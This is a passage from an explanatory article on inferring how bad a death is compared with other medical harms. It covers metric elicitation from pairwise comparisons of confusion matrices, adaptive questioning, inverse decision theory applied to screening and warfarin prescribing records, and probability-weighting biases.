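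The method comes from computer science. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues wanted a better way to choose the goal for software that sorts cases into two groups (*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, 2019). Developers often aim for accuracy, the share of correct decisions, which counts both kinds of mistake equally. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who must weigh the side effects of treating healthy patients against the deaths of sick patients left untreated. She may be unable to put a number on that trade-off, but she can probably say which of two sets of results is better.

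### The table of correct and mistaken decisions

A yes-or-no treatment rule sorts patients into four groups, and the table that counts them is called a confusion matrix. Here are two invented rules for 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have a disease that kills one in ten of those left untreated. We assume that all treated patients survive and that untreated survivors suffer no other harm.

| Per 10,000 patients | Rule A | Rule B |
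|---|---|---|
| Sick and treated | 160 | 180 |
| Sick and untreated | 40 | 20 |
| Well and untreated | 9,500 | 9,100 |
| Well and treated (needless treatments) | 300 | 700 |
| Deaths | 4 | 2 |

The numbers of sick and well patients are the same under both rules, so two figures for each rule are enough to calculate the rest. Hiranandani and colleagues use the figures for the two kinds of correct decision, but those for the two kinds of mistake work just as well.

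They then assume that the expert's measure is linear, which means that every mistake of the same kind adds the same amount:

total cost = (deaths × cost of a death) + (needless treatments × cost of a needless treatment).

Rule B prevents two more deaths than rule A but leads to 400 more needless treatments. An expert who chooses rule A therefore considers a death less bad than 200 needless treatments, and one who chooses rule B considers it worse. Since one missed case in ten ends in death, an expert who chooses rule A also considers a missed case less than 20 times as bad as a needless treatment. By the threshold formula, the lowest probability of disease at which she should treat a patient is then above 1/21, or 4.8%.

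The linear assumption is easy to test. If the expert prefers rule A, she should also prefer 40 deaths and 3,000 needless treatments to 20 deaths and 7,000. If she doesn't, the cost of a death depends on how many deaths there are. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the method to measures with squared terms. These can represent a view like hers but have more weights to estimate.

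### Narrowing the range

Suppose an expert thinks a death is as bad as 150 needless treatments but can't state that number. The interviewer assumes only that it is between 10 and 10,000. She leaves rule A and the two deaths under rule B unchanged, and varies the number of needless treatments under rule B so that each answer halves the range on a logarithmic scale. Each ratio she tests is the square root of the product of the current limits, so the first is √(10 × 10,000), or about 316.

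| Question | Needless treatments under B | Ratio tested | Choice | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 932 | 316 | A | 10 to 316 |
| 2 | 412 | 56 | B | 56 to 316 |
| 3 | 567 | 133 | B | 133 to 316 |
| 4 | 711 | 205 | A | 133 to 205 |
| 5 | 631 | 165 | A | 133 to 165 |
| 6 | 597 | 149 | B | 149 to 165 |
| 7 | 614 | 157 | A | 149 to 157 |

If the expert's answers are consistent, the upper limit is 11% above the lower one after six answers and 5.5% above it after seven, wherever in the range her ratio lies.

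A single wrong answer can make the final estimate badly wrong, because the search never returns to a range it has ruled out. If the expert mistakenly chooses B on the first question, the range becomes 316 to 10,000. Even if she answers the other six questions correctly, choosing A each time, the search ends at 316 to 334, more than twice her real ratio. A mistake on the seventh question would only move the final range to between 157 and 165. Six identical answers in a row are unusual, so an interviewer who sees a run like that should ask the first question again.

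### What the guarantees cover

Hiranandani and colleagues prove that their search tolerates some wrong answers. They assume that the expert may err when the two tables are almost equally good by her own measure, and that otherwise she always answers correctly. Under these conditions,

error in the weights ≤ √2 × ε + (2 / k₀) × √(2 × k₁ × noise).

Here ε is the width at which the search stops, and the noise is the largest difference between two tables at which she might still choose the worse one. k₀ and k₁ are lower and upper bounds on the density of patients near her ideal threshold. If few patients are near it, k₀ is small and the error may be large, because moving the threshold hardly changes the table, so her choices give little information. Hiranandani and colleagues also prove that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that no method can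 improve on that rate.

The guarantee doesn't cover the slip on the first question above, because 316 is far from 150. It is stricter than the logit model used in choice experiments, which allows a person to sometimes pick even a much worse option. It also requires accurate tables, which are hard to get when deaths are rare. If two clinics each treated 10,000 patients, one under rule A and the other under rule B, chance alone would give the rule A clinic no more deaths than the rule B clinic about a quarter of the time.

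The published search is slower than the one in the example because it uses only tables that real rules can produce. The software estimates each patient's probability of disease, and each possible threshold gives one table. As the threshold falls, preventing each additional death takes more needless treatments. Suppose a rule C leads to 1 death and 1,200 needless treatments, so that moving from B to C adds 500 needless treatments per death prevented. For someone who thinks a death is as bad as 300 needless treatments, the total harm from A, B and C is equivalent to 1,500, 1,300 and 1,500 needless treatments. Because the total falls to a single lowest point and then rises, the search can find that point by comparing neighbouring thresholds, taking four comparisons to halve the range.

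### Ten people try it

Hiranandani and colleagues first tested the search on computer-generated answers. Hiranandani's 2021 thesis includes a preliminary trial with people, and Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) describe one in detail in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. They built a website that showed pairs of tables for breast cancer diagnosis as flow charts and bar charts. Ten people aged 25 to 28 took part over video calls, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare. After the search had settled on each person's weights, the participants answered 15 more questions about random pairs to test whether the weights predicted their answers.

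The weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's answers, and more than 85% for nine of the ten people. By these weights, a missed cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and for six people the ratio was 6 or 7. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no other method to compare theirs with. Random pairs can be easy to choose between, so a ratio of 6.5 for everybody might have predicted many of the answers too.

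In interviews afterwards, all ten participants said that missing many cancers was worse than raising many false alarms, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Ali and colleagues count this in favour of their method, because participants found it easier to compare tables than to name a number. But some of them may have had no settled ratio, in which case the search produced one anyway.

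The search stopped once the range of possible thresholds was narrower than 5 percentage points. That is precise enough for someone who thinks the two mistakes are about equally bad, but not for someone who thinks one is far worse. For the two participants with a ratio of 31, the final range was about 1.6% to 4.7%, which corresponds to ratios from 63 down to 20. A researcher who wants to elicit the cost of a death should therefore narrow the ratio on a logarithmic scale, as in the seven-question example. The website also showed results per 100 patients, which is too few for a rare death to appear as a whole number.

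### Adding money, time and other costs

Besides making different mistakes, one rule may need an expensive scan and another may make patients wait a week for a result. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds such features to the measure, each with its own weight. It finds each weight with a separate search that compares that feature with the accuracy for one group of cases.

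In tests on synthetic data, the search recovered the true weights to two decimal places. It took 120 questions for two kinds of case and two added features, and 200 for three of each. That is 40 questions per weight, far more than a busy doctor would answer, though a coarser search would need fewer. The tests also used an invented formula for how accuracy trades off against the other features. Bhateja and colleagues say their algorithm would not work as it stands if the questions had to be about existing rules, or if more of a feature were good up to a point and bad beyond it.

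They also warn that the method learns the preferences of one practitioner. A doctor may want a fast rule in order to treat more patients, while each patient would prefer an accurate one. They recommend that users first take a workshop on the interests of the other people affected. They also recommend encrypting the learned weights, because a leak could cause bad publicity. Encryption is a poor choice for the cost of a death, because patients can't object to a number they never see. If a clinic would be embarrassed by its ratio, it should reconsider it.

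The 2026 paper *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* describes a way to elicit preferences about software that may give several possible answers instead of one. Prescribing software could use something similar to leave uncertain cases to the doctor.

### Choosing the next question

The search above is a simple case of adaptive questioning (computer scientists call it active learning), in which the interviewer uses earlier answers to choose the question that would reveal most. If she is already 90% sure what the expert will say, she will probably learn little from the answer. Information theory measures how much an answer reveals in units called bits. A question with two equally likely answers yields 1 bit, while one whose answer she can predict with 90% confidence yields 0.47 bits on average. Seven 1-bit answers can pick out one of 128 slices of the range, which is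 how the example narrowed the range of 10 to 10,000 to a slice 5.5% wide.

Mistakes reduce the information in each answer. If the expert answers one question in five wrongly, regardless of how easy the question is, each answer gives at most 0.28 bits, and reaching the same precision takes at least 25 questions. Repeating a question may not help, since the expert may repeat her mistake or remember what she said. *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles* (2018) points out that a single respondent's answers can't be checked against anyone else's, and proposes letting people answer only when they are quite sure. An "I can't choose" button would give a doctor comparing two rules this option, and would show where her range of uncertainty begins and ends.

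When there are several weights to learn, the interviewer can keep a list of every set of weights that fits the answers so far and ask the question on which their predicted answers differ most. This can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. In a simulation of people working with robots, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates that random questions would take 958 answers to reach a 10% error rate in predicting preferences. Choosing questions by how much information they were expected to give cut this to 563, and another adaptive method cut it to 413. But as the number of outcomes grew, choosing by expected information lost its advantage, and with the largest number of outcomes it did worse than choosing at random.

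### A test with hospital beds

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested adaptive questions on people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants imagined working at a hospital in May 2020 that had too few critical care beds for its COVID-19 patients, and compared policies for deciding who got a bed. The researchers had simulated 25 policies with British data and described each by 14 results, including life-years saved, overall survival, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

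Each person answered ten questions chosen at random and ten chosen by a method called robust, with puzzles in between to clear their memory. The robust method considers every set of weights that fits the answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency. It then picks the question that will lead to the best recommendation under the least favourable of those sets. At the end, participants chose between the policy recommended after the robust questions and the one recommended after the random questions.

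After removing careless and repeated responses, Johnston and colleagues had 193 participants. In the final question, 38 had no preference between the two recommended policies, in some cases because the policies were identical. Of the other 155, 94 chose the robust recommendation and 61 chose the random one. The researchers report this as a 21% advantage, the gap between 61% and 39%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but fewer than half of all 193 participants preferred the robust recommendation.

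The study has other limits. Participants took 6.5 minutes on average to answer 21 questions and three puzzles, which leaves less than 20 seconds per question to compare two policies on 14 results. About half did not work in healthcare. The final question shows which of two policies a person preferred, but neither may have been the best of the 25. Johnston and colleagues add that no method can give weight to a result that the survey leaves out, and they suggest using the recommended policy as a starting point for discussion.

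### When adaptive questions mislead

Choosing each question based on earlier answers works well only if those answers predict later ones well. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), argue that moral preferences may not meet this condition. People may form their views while they answer, and participants in one study of kidney allocation departed from their usual choice 10 to 18% of the time on some repeated cases. Keswani and colleagues simulated people with three kinds of problem and compared two adaptive methods with random questions.

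In one set of simulations, a person's weights changed partway through the survey. When each case had five features and the change came early, the better adaptive method soon did better than random questions again. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, for the rest of the survey both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. They were still choosing questions to suit the person's earlier preferences.

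In other simulations the researchers assumed the wrong model, fitting a weighted sum to people who actually followed if-then rules or cared about features the survey left out. The advantage of adaptive questions shrank as the model got further from the truth, and eventually disappeared.

The source of the noise in people's answers mattered more than the amount. The better adaptive method still beat random questions when a person applied stable weights with some error, but usually not when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next.

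A wrong model could also make the seven-question search give a misleading answer. Suppose an expert will not accept more than three deaths per 10,000 patients, but within that limit cares only about avoiding needless treatments. If the interviewer offers her four deaths or two, she always chooses two, and the search result is that a death is as bad as about 10,000 needless treatments. If the interviewer instead offers three deaths or one, she always chooses three, and the result is about 10. Her answers are consistent within each search, so the interviewer would not detect the problem without also varying the number of deaths.

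Keswani and colleagues' results are compatible with Johnston and colleagues'. The simulations involved no real people and tested different adaptive methods, while the hospital study lasted a few minutes and couldn't show whether participants would have given the same answers a week later. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding or discounting early answers and allowing for more complex models, but most of these remedies require knowing in advance what is wrong. In more recent work on robots, such as *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the system tries to detect which features a person's earlier input left unclear and asks about those.

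Adaptive questions are worth using to estimate a single ratio, such as how bad a death is compared with a needless treatment, because there are few features to get wrong. The interviewer should start with some practice questions that don't count and finish with a few that the adaptive method did not choose, including some with different numbers of deaths. If the estimated ratio doesn't predict the answers to those final questions, she should not use it.

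### When population figures help

Population figures are most useful when a death is too rare to picture as a risk to one person, because four deaths versus two among 10,000 patients is easier to grasp than 0.04% versus 0.02%. The format also suits someone choosing a rule for a whole clinic, because the table shows what she is deciding.

For the man with atrial fibrillation, using a larger population adds little, because the figures per 100 patients were already easy to read. But if his drug also caused fatal liver failure in 2 patients per 10,000, the larger population would make that risk visible.

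A total also doesn't show who is harmed. The table would look the same whether Rule A's four deaths were spread across all patients or were all among people over 85 whom the rule rarely treats. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) gives each group its own table and lets the expert's measure penalise differences between groups. But four deaths divided among six age groups average less than one per group, so the tables would again contain tiny numbers unless the population were larger.

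Even a separate table for each group describes averages. One patient may dread a bleed because his brother died of one, while another would put up with almost anything to avoid a stroke, but the table counts each as one patient in 10,000. An expert's choice between two rules can give the clinic a starting ratio, but the doctor still has to ask each patient whether it is close to their own.

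## Reading the cost from decisions already made

A clinic that has prescribed anticoagulants for years has records of which patients got the drug, and these records are evidence of how its doctors weigh a death against a bleed. Inverse decision theory infers a decision-maker's cost ratio from yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. It starts with the probabilities and the decisions and works out which costs would make those decisions the best ones, whereas ordinary decision theory works out the best decision from probabilities and costs.

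This method uses decisions that affected real patients, so nobody has to answer a hypothetical question. But the researcher has to supply the probabilities and assume that the doctor was trying to minimise expected loss.

### Cervical screening

A group of statisticians and doctors in Texas developed the method to study screening for lesions in the cervix that may turn into cancer. Under the standard of care, every woman had a Pap smear, which samples cells from the cervix. If it was positive, she had a colposcopy, an examination with a magnifying instrument, and if that was positive, she had a biopsy. Doctors treated her only if the biopsy was also positive. The group could estimate how often each test was wrong, but found it hard to say how bad a missed lesion or a needless treatment was.

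Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, assumed that the standard strategy was the best available and looked for the costs that would make this true. They took the accuracy of the tests from the literature and from a sample of 624 women. Whether an alternative, such as skipping the biopsy, is better than the standard depends on the costs. Requiring the standard to be better than every alternative gives a set of inequalities, which usually limit the costs to a range rather than a single value.

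One of their results is that skipping the biopsy is better if needlessly treating a healthy woman is less than 1.4 times as bad as a biopsy. A simplified calculation shows where such a number comes from. A biopsy costs every woman something but spares the healthy ones a needless treatment. If biopsies never erred, and a share f of the women who reached this stage were healthy, the biopsy would be worthwhile when

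f × cost of a needless treatment > cost of a biopsy.

A limit of 1.4 corresponds to an f of 1/1.4, or about 71%. Anyone who follows the standard acts as if a needless treatment is at least 1.4 times as bad as a biopsy.

Swartz and colleagues also found that the ratio of cost to benefit was at least 0.0862. If this is the ratio H / B from the threshold formula, a missed lesion is at most 11.6 times as bad as a needless treatment. This lower limit doesn't support their conclusion that the standard has a high benefit relative to its cost, because the true ratio could be far higher. Calculating the cost of a death also requires the share of missed lesions that lead to one. If 1 in 100 did and the rest did no harm, a death would be at most 1,160 times as bad as a needless treatment.

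The same five researchers later reached opposite conclusions about the standard in two papers. *Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) reports evidence that supports the standard. *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007) finds that the standard is probably not optimal, and that a biopsy for every woman with a positive Pap smear would be better.

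Davies and colleagues describe two uses for the method. Someone who trusts a rule can learn the costs from it. Someone who doubts the rule can work out what costs would justify it and check whether they are reasonable, which takes outside evidence such as a survey of patients. If a clinic's prescribing implied that a death is only twice as bad as a minor bleed, it would be more sensible to conclude that the clinic was prescribing badly than that its doctors cared so little about death.

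### From four costs to one

Laidlaw and Russell analyse the simplest case, in which a patient either has a disease or doesn't and the doctor either treats or doesn't. Suppose a doctor assigns these invented costs to the four possible results:

| | Well | Sick |
|---|---|---|
| Not treated | 0 | 128 |
| Treated | 2 | 30 |

Treating a well patient adds 2 to the total, and failing to treat a sick one adds 98. Every sick patient suffers a further harm of 30 whatever the doctor does, so this harm can't affect her choice. Dividing the two avoidable costs by their sum gives 0.02 for a needless treatment, which Laidlaw and Russell call c, and 0.98, or 1 − c, for a missed case. The cost ratio is (1 − c) / c, or 49 in this example. The general proof follows the same steps.

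Since c is the H / (H + B) of the threshold formula, an optimal doctor treats whenever the probability of disease is at least c. The researcher can therefore find c by looking for the probability at which the doctor's decisions switch:

| Probability of disease | Treated? |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | No |
| 1.7% | No |
| 2.3% | Yes |
| 9% | Yes |

Here c is between 1.7% and 2.3%, so a missed case is between 42 and 58 times as bad as a needless treatment. This range comes from the middle two patients, and the patients at 0.6% and 9% don't narrow it.

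The man's diagnosis of atrial fibrillation is certain, so the relevant threshold is the level of risk at which his doctor starts to prescribe. Suppose again that the drug cuts every patient's risks of death and disability by the same proportion and causes eight non-disabling events per 100 patients, whatever their risk. According to her records, the doctor prescribes only to patients with at least half the man's risk. For patients at that level, the drug prevents 1.915 / 2, or about 0.96, death-equivalents per 100. If she is indifferent between prescribing and not prescribing at that level, she considers a death as bad as 8 / 0.96, or about 8.4, non-disabling events. If she started only at three-quarters of the man's risk, the figure would be 5.6, the same as in the survey.

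### How many decisions it takes

Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can infer a doctor's threshold from decisions about only patients who are certainly sick or certainly well. A doctor with a c of 25% and one with a c of 75% would make the same decisions about these patients, so any estimate close to one doctor's c must be far from the other's.

With uncertain cases, the researcher needs at least one patient just above the threshold and one just below it. Let s be the share of patients whose probability of disease is within the desired precision above the threshold, and suppose the share below it is the same. The chance that m patients all miss one of these strips is (1 − s)^m, which is no more than e^(−sm). For the whole method to fail with probability at most δ, each strip can have a failure probability of δ/2, which gives

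number of decisions needed = ln(2/δ) / s.

Since s is roughly the density of cases near the threshold times the precision, the number of decisions needed grows as 1 / (density × precision).

For example, suppose 5% of patients have a probability of disease between 1% and 3%, spread evenly, and the doctor's threshold is 2%. The researcher needs 148 decisions to be 95% sure of finding the threshold to within 1 percentage point, and 738 to be as sure of finding it to within 0.2 points. A doctor might take years to make that many decisions of one kind, but a language model could make them in an afternoon.

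Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. Intuitively, two doctors whose thresholds are slightly more than twice the precision apart make the same decisions until a patient falls between the two thresholds. Until then, nobody can tell which doctor made the decisions.

### Small errors and large ratios

A precision of 1 percentage point sounds good, but its effect on the cost ratio depends on where the threshold is.

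| Threshold | Cost ratio | If the true threshold is 1 point lower | If it is 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 9 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| 2% | 49 | 99 | 32 |

Doctors treat at low probabilities when missing a case would be a disaster, and a small error in a low threshold changes the cost ratio a lot. The ratio is therefore hardest to measure for the gravest outcomes. In the earlier example, the hospital's 2% treatment threshold gave a ratio of 49, which made a death as bad as 490 miserable nights. If that threshold were off by up to 1 percentage point, the figure could be anywhere from about 320 to 990.

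The researcher's margin of error therefore has to shrink in proportion to the threshold. If 738 decisions are enough to estimate a threshold of 2%, she would need about 7,400 to estimate one of 0.2% with the same relative accuracy, assuming cases are as dense around 0.2% as around 2%. Low probabilities are often more common than high ones, which would reduce the number. But she would also have to know each patient's probability of disease to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and few clinical prediction models are that accurate.

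Collecting more decisions doesn't help if the probabilities are wrong in the same direction every time. Suppose a doctor starts treating patients when their risk is 2% according to the data, but she believes it is 4%. She acts on her belief, so her c is 4% and her true cost ratio is 24. A researcher who uses the probabilities in the data will estimate a ratio of 49, and ten thousand more records will only make the researcher more confident in that wrong estimate. Laidlaw and Russell concede that their assumption that the probabilities are known rarely holds in practice.

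The same problem arises with the decision to prescribe the man's anticoagulant. If a doctor who starts prescribing at half the man's risk believes that the drug causes 11 extra events per 100 patients instead of 8, she considers a death as bad as about 11.5 events, not 8.4. A doctor who overestimates the risk of bleeding will therefore seem to care less about death than she does.

### Doctors who overlook evidence

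A busy doctor may ignore part of a patient's record. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the doctor makes the best use of the evidence she does consider, a researcher can still infer her c.

Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat a possible clot by heart rate alone, ignoring a blood test. Clots are present in 3% of patients with a fast heart rate and 1% of those with a slow one, and she treats only the first group. A researcher who includes the blood test in her calculations will find that the doctor treated some patients with a 0.5% probability of a clot (fast heart rate, negative test) and left others with a 5% probability untreated (slow heart rate, positive test), so no threshold fits the decisions. If the researcher recalculates the probabilities from heart rate alone, a threshold does fit, and c is between 1% and 3%. The same formula as before gives the number of decisions needed, using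 the recalculated probabilities.

If the researcher doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignored, the researcher has to work that out too. Halving the error then takes about four times as many decisions. The proof also requires that, as the doctor's threshold changes, how well rules based on other evidence can imitate her rule changes only gradually. Laidlaw and Russell give an example in which this condition fails and nobody can recover c.

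Even with unlimited data, a researcher can't recover the exact ratio by knowing only that a doctor's decisions are close to optimal. A doctor who starts treating at 2% might have a c of 2.5% and be slightly careless, and the extra loss would be too small to rule this out. The researcher also has to know what kind of mistake the doctor makes.

### Whether doctors use thresholds at all

*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested the threshold model on 41 participants, all but two of them practising physicians. Each read three cases of possible pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) and three of acute myeloid leukaemia (a blood cancer). The researchers varied how large the benefit of treatment was compared with its harm. The table shows how many participants chose to treat.

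| Benefit compared with harm | Pulmonary embolism | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 88% |
| Intermediate | 98% | 66% |
| Low | 39% | 20% |

Fewer doctors treated when treatment was less worthwhile, which fits the threshold model but also fits almost any sensible account of medical decisions. Inverse decision theory needs a doctor with fixed values to switch from not treating to treating at a particular probability of disease. The three embolism cases couldn't test this because they all put that probability at 50%.

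The cases with a low benefit are the most informative. The paper's tables imply that, under expected utility theory and with the published benefits and harms, treatment was the better choice in all six cases. But 25 of the 41 participants declined to treat the embolism in the low-benefit case. By the threshold formula, they acted as if a needless treatment was worse than a missed embolism, the reverse of what the published figures implied. Poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain their choices, because the researchers had given them the benefits and harms and, before the intermediate case, a calculated threshold. Most also said they knew the principles of decision analysis.

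The participants' regret ratings help explain the refusals. On the two regret scales described earlier, the median cost ratio was 3.2 in the intermediate embolism case and 0.98 in the low-benefit case. These ratios give thresholds of 24% and just over 50%. At a 50% probability of embolism, about half the participants should therefore have declined in the low-benefit case.

The model that agreed best with the decisions overall combines the calculated threshold with the regret ratings, to represent both analysis and intuition. Its odds of agreeing with a decision were 2.61 times those of expected utility theory and 1.75 times those of regret alone (the paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but the confidence intervals fit only this order). A model that uses both sources can fit the data more easily, and the sample was small. Still, a researcher who inferred a cost ratio from these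 decisions using expected utility theory alone would have misunderstood many participants.

Ordinary prescribing records also show no sharp threshold for treatment. *Patterns of Warfarin Use in Subgroups of Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Mohammed, Marshall and colleagues, 2013) examined 50,361 patients at 430 general practices in the United Kingdom. It found that 37% of patients at low risk of stroke used warfarin, compared with 47% at moderate risk and 55% at high risk. If every doctor applied the same threshold to this risk score, use would jump from almost no patients below it to almost all patients above it. The gradual rise could mean that doctors have different thresholds, or that stroke risk is only a small part of what they consider. A single cost of a death fitted to all 430 practices would therefore be an average that may not match any individual doctor's judgment.

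### After a patient bleeds

If prescribing records reflected only stable values and accurate estimates of risk, one patient's bleed should have little effect on how a doctor treats the next patient. Choudhry and colleagues tested this with Ontario health records in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2006). They identified 530 physicians who had a patient admitted to hospital with a serious bleed while taking warfarin. For each physician, they compared two other patients with atrial fibrillation, one treated in the 90 days before the bleed and one treated in the 90 days after it.

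Before the bleed, 48.5% of these other patients received warfarin, compared with 41.9% afterwards. After adjustment for the patients' risks of stroke and bleeding, the odds of a prescription fell by 21% (95% interval 0 to 38%). They were 40% lower for patients treated three to six months after the bleed, and still 28% lower after nine months to a year. Prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, heart and blood pressure drugs that the researchers used as a comparison, did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the physicians had started treating a different kind of patient or prescribing less in general.

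The study also covered 704 physicians who had a patient with atrial fibrillation suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin. Of their other patients, 36.9% received warfarin before the stroke and 35.9% after it. The study could reliably detect only a rise of about 30% or more in the odds of receiving warfarin, so a smaller rise remains possible.

Choudhry and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of a bleed. One is that the physician's beliefs change. A dramatic bleed is easy to remember, so she may start to overestimate how often warfarin causes one. The other is that what she counts as a cost changes. She may regret harm she caused by acting more than harm she failed to prevent, and want to avoid feeling that regret again.

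A prescribing record can't show whether a doctor's beliefs or her values have changed. Suppose the man's doctor used to prescribe to patients with at least half his risk, and after a bleed she requires at least 70% of it. If her beliefs are unchanged, she used to consider a death as bad as 8.4 non-disabling events and now considers it as bad as 6.0. If her values are unchanged, she now believes that the drug causes 11.2 extra events per 100 patients, up from 8. Asking her how many extra events she expects would help to show which changed, and trial data might correct her estimate if it is wrong.

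### What else goes into a decision

Doctors' fear of blame can distort the costs inferred from their decisions. Nakamura, in a memo to a Japanese health ministry committee on compensating patients harmed by cancer drugs, cited the warfarin study as a warning. He suggested that doctors see a stroke as the disease getting worse and a bleed as their own doing, and he worried that the risk of lawsuits would make them hold back treatment. The study did not measure blame, so this is a conjecture. In the earlier table of four costs, a needless treatment added 2 and a missed case 98. If fear of blame adds another 2 to every needless treatment, the cost ratio inferred from a doctor's decisions falls from 49 to 24.5, even though she thinks the patients' outcomes are exactly as bad as before. A researcher could try to isolate the effect by comparing decisions before and after a change in liability law.

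Payment causes a similar problem. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, to test whether a doctor treats them alike. Suppose c is 2% for insured patients and 4% for uninsured ones. The doctor may care less about missing disease in the uninsured, she may be trying to spare them a bill they can't afford, or the hospital may earn less from treating them. The comparison reveals a difference worth investigating, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

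Patients' wishes can also affect the record. If a doctor offers the anticoagulant to everyone at the man's level of risk and a third refuse, the prescribing data make her look reluctant to prescribe it. The researcher needs to know what the doctor offered as well as what the patients took.

Databases often omit some of a doctor's reasons for withholding a drug. In the survey *Impact of stated barriers on proposed warfarin prescription for atrial fibrillation*, Canadian physicians said they would be less likely to prescribe warfarin to patients who might fall or who they expected would take it unreliably. Suppose a doctor treats robust patients when their risk is above 2%, but considers needless treatment three times as harmful for frail patients. If the benefit to the sick is the same, her threshold for frail patients is 5.8%. A researcher whose data don't include frailty sees nobody treated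 below 2%, everybody treated above 5.8%, and an apparently random mixture in between. The doctor has been consistent, but the single ratio of benefit to harm that best fits her decisions could be anywhere from 16 to 49.

The survey also shows a gap between what doctors report and what they do. Every group of doctors reported prescribing warfarin to 70 to 75% of patients with atrial fibrillation, more than most studies of actual use have found.

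### Modelling the other influences

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, provide a framework for including some of these influences. They divide a decision into two steps, in which the person forms a belief from what she observes and then chooses an action based on that belief. Either step can differ from what an ideal decision-maker would do. The researcher sets some parts of the model to their ideal values and estimates the rest from behaviour.

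The researcher has to assume something, because almost any values could explain a person's behaviour if there are no limits on what the person might believe or how badly they might reason. For the doctor whose patient bled, the researcher could assume that the doctor believed the trial figures for the drug's risks, and estimate the cost the doctor assigns to a death. Or she could take the cost of a death from the doctor's answer to a standard gamble, and estimate how much the doctor exaggerates the risk of bleeding. Either approach gives a precise number, but its accuracy depends on the assumption.

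The framework can also represent habit as a default action with a penalty for departing from it. A doctor with strong habits would prescribe at similar rates to patients with very different risks. Payment and fear of blame are harder to include, because the researcher needs some decisions in which they varied and the medical facts did not. No model can recover a fact that the doctor noticed but nobody recorded, unless that fact is correlated with something else in the data.

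A doctor's choice of tests is further evidence of how bad she considers a missed disease. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, model someone who decides which tests to order and when to stop, knowing that a complication may occur before she reaches a diagnosis. From her choices they infer how much weight she puts on accuracy, speed and the cost of the tests, with a separate penalty for missing each disease. For example, suppose a test never errs, and without it the doctor would send the patient home. If she orders it when the probability of a fatal disease is 1%, she considers a missed case at least 100 times as bad as the test. If she doesn't order it when the probability is 0.5%, she considers a missed case at most 200 times as bad.

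A clinic that plans to use its records in this way could ask doctors to write down the probability they have in mind for each difficult decision, along with any reason that isn't in the notes. If the doctor who treats from 2% writes "4%", the researcher knows to report a ratio of 24. Doctors should write their estimates before they decide, because a doctor who has already decided to treat may choose a number that justifies treatment.

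## Why answers about rare deaths go wrong and how to check them

If a doctor writes down her estimate of a risk, a researcher can allow for any error in it. But people can also make mistakes when they know the exact risk. They may give a small risk too much weight, ignore its size, or change their answer when the interviewer rewords the question. Some of these errors can change the inferred cost of a death tenfold.

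### Small risks that count for too much

Expected loss multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability, but most people don't weigh outcomes this way. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, replace the probability with a decision weight, which is how much an outcome with that probability counts in a person's choices. For losses, the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

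A 1% risk gets a weight of 4%, a 36% risk gets 37%, and a 90% risk gets only 77%.

Suppose a patient answering a standard gamble accepts at most a 1% risk of death to escape a bleed. Taken at face value, his answer implies that he thinks a death is 100 times as bad as the bleed. But if he weighted the 1% risk as if it were 4%, he thinks a death is only 25 times as bad, and the uncorrected estimate is four times too high.

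Overweighting also makes different gambles give different ratios. If a death is 44 times as bad as a bleed for someone who weighs risks by this formula, he would, when asked directly, accept a 0.44% risk of death to avoid the bleed, which implies a ratio of about 230. Chaining the question through severe disability would give a ratio of 139. Both are too high, but the chained ratio is closer to 44 because it uses larger risks.

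The figure of 0.69 is a median for 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. Tversky and Kahneman claim that their formula fits reasonably well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and that nearer zero people may greatly overweight a probability or neglect it altogether. Their results at 1% varied with the size of the loss. The median student thought a 1% chance of losing $200 was as bad as losing $3 for certain, which is 1.5 times the average loss of $2. A 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as losing $14 for certain, or 3.5 times the average loss. The fourfold error is therefore a rough guide. A patient who treats 1 in 10,000 as zero makes the opposite mistake, accepting the risk for almost any benefit and so appearing to care very little about death.

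### Correcting a gamble with a formula

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose using these weights to undo the distortion. Their method also corrects for loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

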